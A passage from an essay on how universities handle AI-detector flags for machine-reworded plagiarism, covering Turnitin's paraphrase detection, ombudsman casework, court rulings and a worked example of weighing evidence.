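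There is little evidence on how common that is. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites research by Arslan and colleagues, who found that international students in Britain use AI tools mainly to overcome language barriers, cope with unfamiliar academic conventions and meet the expected standard of writing. That explains why students use the tools, but not how many polish whole paragraphs. Karr and colleagues' figures for recent abstracts do not help much either, since nobody knows which of the flagged authors had polished their own text. A direct test of Wahle and colleagues' claim would have to count both honest polishing and disguised copying in the same group of students.

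### What Turnitin's check covers

Turnitin added paraphrase detection to its AI check on 16 July 2024. The University of Bristol's *New Turnitin AI paraphrasing detection* told staff that the feature would run automatically on every assignment and flag text modified by an AI paraphrasing tool as likely AI-generated. In late August 2025 the company added detection of humanizers, which it calls bypassers. Kelly, in *New Turnitin Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, reports that humanizer detection works only in English. Turnitin's account of its October 2026 model update does not mention any new ability to find reworded sources.

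All of this concerns writing that an AI produced in the first place. At the 2024 launch, Turnitin said it was targeting "AI-written text that was modified by AI paraphrasing tools", and its current guide keeps that scope while adding word spinners and bypassers. If a student copies a journal article and has a language model reword it, the result falls outside that scope because a person wrote the original. The AI check now covers seven languages, but paraphrase detection still covers only one.

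The check may still catch some of these articles. Turnitin also refers in the guide to text that AI tools "generated or modified", and its prediction about Grammarly's paraphrasing feature must apply to people's own drafts, since most users would paste those in. But the company gives no recall figure for reworded human text, and there seems to be no independent test of Turnitin on such text. The 2023 comparison that included Turnitin did not cover it, and the later tests by Perrone and Romano and by Karr and colleagues covered other detectors.

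Even if Turnitin caught machine-paraphrased plagiarism, its label would be misleading. The report counts reworded text as part of the AI-generated total, so a teacher who sees it will ask the student about ChatGPT, when the sensible next step is to look for the article that was reworded. The similarity score will not lead the teacher to look for it either, since rewording has probably lowered the score.

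An accused student would also have trouble questioning the result. Turnitin names 33 language models that it can detect, the newest from March 2026, but withholds the names of the paraphrasing tools because a list would help students evade detection. That is a fair reason, but without the list nobody at a hearing can find out whether the company ever tested the tool the student admits to using, or the translation program the student thinks caused the flag. The company concedes that individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms". A score can also change if someone resubmits the document after an update, so a university that relies on a score should at least keep the original report and its date.

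### The rule against relying on the score alone

Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* help page warns that its model can misidentify both human and AI text and should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Idaho State University gives its staff the same warning and adds that the model may also misidentify AI-paraphrased text.

The researchers behind the classifiers became more careful too. In the GPT-3 study, also from 2022, Wahle and colleagues wrote that a team of experts should make the final decision, since a false accusation could ruin a researcher's career. They added that their models give no sources and so can only pick out passages for closer discussion. That caution is hard to reconcile with the phrase "a strong indicator of deliberate misconduct". Readers in the study also did little better than chance at identifying GPT-3's paraphrases, so experts can't settle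 a case by rereading the flagged passage and need other evidence.

A rule against relying on the score alone doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for such evidence. Washington State University already had that rule when Davis reported that a third of its AI hearings had failed for lack of other evidence. The WSU Faculty Senate objected that the university had cancelled the detector over a use it already prohibited. The Senate said some teachers had found the detector a useful checkpoint that led them to spend more time comparing a submission with the student's earlier writing.

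Both can be right, because the rule governs how a board should decide, while the harm to the student starts when a teacher files the accusation. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* tells teachers that no single item should stand alone and that the board looks for "patterns, inconsistencies, and corroboration". A university could apply that requirement earlier by refusing any accusation that lacks at least one piece of evidence that would still exist if nobody had run the detector. The original source text would meet this requirement, and so would a fabricated reference. A teacher's feeling that the flagged paragraph "sounds like AI" would not, because the flag may have caused that feeling.

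### How the ombudsman and the courts have ruled

The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct puts the burden on the university to prove that the student did what it alleges. Decision-makers have to understand the strengths and limits of detection software and weigh its results against other information. The university should share all its evidence with the student, including the software's report. It should also consider whether disability or a second language could have biased its assumptions about the writing.

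The OIA's case summaries show how universities fell short of this. The table covers the five students accused of misusing AI.

| What the university relied on | What the student offered | Outcome at the OIA |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin's AI score, a viva and a panel | An explanation about looking up synonyms | Partly upheld. The university never showed what proved the use of AI, and never asked for notes or drafts |
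| Turnitin's AI score and a viva | Use of Grammarly, which the student thought the rules allowed | Upheld. The student saw none of the evidence before the viva |
| A detector's report and a comparison with other essays | Planning notes, and an earlier flag that had proved wrong | Upheld. The university then reconsidered and found no misconduct |
| Turnitin's AI score and false references | The correct sources and earlier versions of the essay | Settled. The university had not engaged with this evidence, and agreed to reconsider |
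| An admission in the viva, and a declaration form that left out the use of AI | An appeal on procedural grounds | Not upheld |

Aformeziem calls such cases the "predictable consequence" of using unreliable tools on international students. The summaries support a narrower conclusion about how universities follow up a flag. In all four cases that began with one, the university did more than read the score, so each could have claimed to follow the rule against relying on it alone. The OIA criticised the follow-up, such as a viva that tested the student's knowledge but gave them no chance to explain how they had worked. In the synonym case, it also let a separate finding of collusion stand because someone else's help had gone beyond what the proofreading policy allowed. The OIA receives few complaints about AI and presumably chose these as lessons, so they can't show how often universities get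 such cases wrong.

The OIA applied a similar standard when an MBA student argued that a detector had shown their dissertation feedback to be partly AI-generated. It did not uphold the complaint.

The fullest court ruling on a detector score is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), decided by the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a New York trial court. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby for using Grammarly's generative AI, which he denied. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

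The judge annulled the finding in January 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to Turnitin's accuracy. The professor had since emailed Newby, advising him to contest the decision and remind the integrity office that AI had not written the essay, which the judge thought undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the other detectors' results, and let the official who made the decision hear the appeal. New York courts consider only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so a university with the same score and a fair procedure might well have won. The judge also treated the results from two free detectors as evidence the university should have considered, which is a generous view of detectors.

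In October 2026, a student in Dubai lost his court challenge to his dismissal from a master's programme. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the university had dismissed him after an investigator found AI-generated passages and text copied without proper acknowledgement in his law thesis. The student argued that detection software was unreliable. The Court of Cassation ruled that this did not undo the other evidence, since a court-appointed expert had found fabricated references and court rulings that did not exist.

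In the settled case above, fabricated references were not enough for the OIA. The student had produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, and the university had not explained why these failed to persuade it. In the Dubai case, the expert checked the citations against the law. An invented ruling is a fault in a law thesis whoever or whatever wrote it, so the finding stands even if every detector was wrong.

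German cases show two ways an inquiry can begin. In a Munich case in Gesetze Bayern (2024), Bavaria's database of laws and rulings, the university treated a detector's 71% result as an initial suspicion and then had a professor examine the essay in detail. In a school case before the Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2025), the city's administrative court, an English teacher became suspicious because the spelling, grammar and sentence structure in a pupil's reading log differed clearly from those in a class test on the same book 11 days later. Such a comparison needs no detector, and the pupil can see both texts, but it is weak evidence about rewording because most people write worse in a test than at home with a dictionary.

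### A flagged paragraph with no matching source

Suppose a history student whose first language is Portuguese submits a 2,500-word essay on the 1755 Lisbon earthquake. The similarity score is 4%, all of it from quotations and the bibliography. A paraphrase classifier scores one 320-word paragraph, about the rebuilding of the city, at 97%. The course lets students use AI to improve their English if they declare it on the cover sheet, and this student declared nothing.

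The teacher should look for a source before contacting the student, because a search doesn't harm the student. The flagged paragraph cites one book, so the teacher should check that first, then the reading list, then search the library's collections by meaning. Figures and names make the best search terms, since paraphrasing usually leaves them unchanged. The teacher should also write down beforehand what would count as a match, for example four specific details in the same order, at least one of them missing from the standard accounts. A colleague who doesn't know which paragraph the classifier flagged could then judge any candidate source, which reduces the risk of seeing a match because one expects it.

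If the search turns up an uncited article with the same street widths, in the same order and with the same misprinted date, the teacher has a plagiarism case and no longer needs the classifier. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that in ordinary copying cases "the source existed, the date existed, and you could prove the misconduct". Finding a source by its content puts the teacher close to that position. The student can still say that both texts drew on the book cited in the essay, but the teacher can check that too.

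If the search finds nothing, the teacher can ask the student about the paragraph. The university, following the OIA's principles, writes to tell the student which passage is in question, why, and which rule they may have broken. It encloses the classifier's report, gives reasonable notice of a meeting, and asks for notes and drafts.

The file's editing history is often the most helpful evidence, but it is easy to misread. A paragraph that arrives in a single paste could have been copied, or the student could have pasted their own text into a chatbot and pasted the result back. The teacher needs to see what was there before the paste. If an older version has the same figures in clumsier English, the content was probably the student's own. If nothing was there, the source remains uncertain, because people also draft in other programs or on paper. The OIA advises universities that rely on such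 data to explain what they think it shows and let the student respond.

The meeting should cover how the student wrote the paragraph as well as what it means. A student who can explain why the planners widened the streets, and where they read about it, has given some evidence of authorship. A student who can't may have forgotten, so the panel should allow for the time that has passed. Someone should take an accurate record, given what happened to the student who looked up synonyms. If the panel wants to compare the essay with earlier work, it should tell the student which pieces it is using. In the autism case, the university had not shared some of that material, and the OIA counted this against the university.

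Suppose the student produces a draft from three days earlier, with the same argument in rougher English, and says that a chatbot corrected it. The classifier correctly flagged the paragraph as reworded by a machine, but the suspicion of plagiarism was wrong. The student still broke a rule by leaving the cover sheet blank. For a first offence, a conversation about declarations is probably enough, and the OIA considers it good practice to educate rather than punish students for minor or first offences. The case would be different if the student had admitted in the meeting to submitting unreferenced AI text and had also not declared it on the form. In the one such case among its summaries, the OIA sided with the university.

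### When the inquiry finds nothing

The hardest case is a student who has no drafts, denies using any program on the paragraph, and can discuss it reasonably well. Universities in England and Wales generally decide such cases on the balance of probabilities, so an examiner may be tempted to work out whether the chance of copying exceeds 50%.

This example again uses the pile of 10,000 passages, 200 of them copied and machine-reworded, and a detector with 64% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It assumes that a search finds the source of a copied passage 51% of the time and never returns a false source, and that 90% of plagiarists and 20% of honest students cannot produce a draft. All of these figures are invented or borrowed from earlier examples. The table gives the chance that a flagged passage is copied, first when the pile also contains 500 passages that students wrote and polished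 themselves, and then when it contains none.

| Evidence so far | With 500 polished passages | With no polished passages |
|---|---|---|
| A flag | 28% | 93% |
| A flag, and a search that finds no source | 16% | 86% |
| A flag, no source and no drafts | 46% | 97% |

The failed search for a source lowers the chance of copying in both columns, so an examiner should count it in the student's favour. Few people under suspicion get that benefit, because investigators naturally conclude that the source must be somewhere else.

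The student behaved identically in both columns, so a university could not settle the case by pointing out that 97% is far above the standard of proof. Whether the figure is 46% or 97% depends on how many classmates polish their drafts, which the university has not measured. It also depends on the false positive rate, and the 97% drops to about 74% if that rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. The student can't contest any of these numbers, since they describe other people and a commercial program. A university that must give reasons for its finding would have only these numbers to offer.

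It should therefore close the case. The teacher marks the essay on its merits and can mark down a paragraph for uncited claims. The student gets a letter saying the matter is over, and the flag stays off the record so that a later panel can't treat it as a first offence. The student with autism had already received one wrong flag before the disputed one. A program that wrongly flags a person's style will probably do so again, so two flags on one writer are much weaker evidence than they seem.

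This policy will let some plagiarists go. A department that finds this unacceptable can collect notes and drafts from the whole class, or talk briefly with every student about their essay, so that it has evidence before it suspects anyone. Goldbach also wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. Aformeziem, who recommends staged submissions and oral defences, concedes that they take more staff time per student and that this is why universities turned to detection software.
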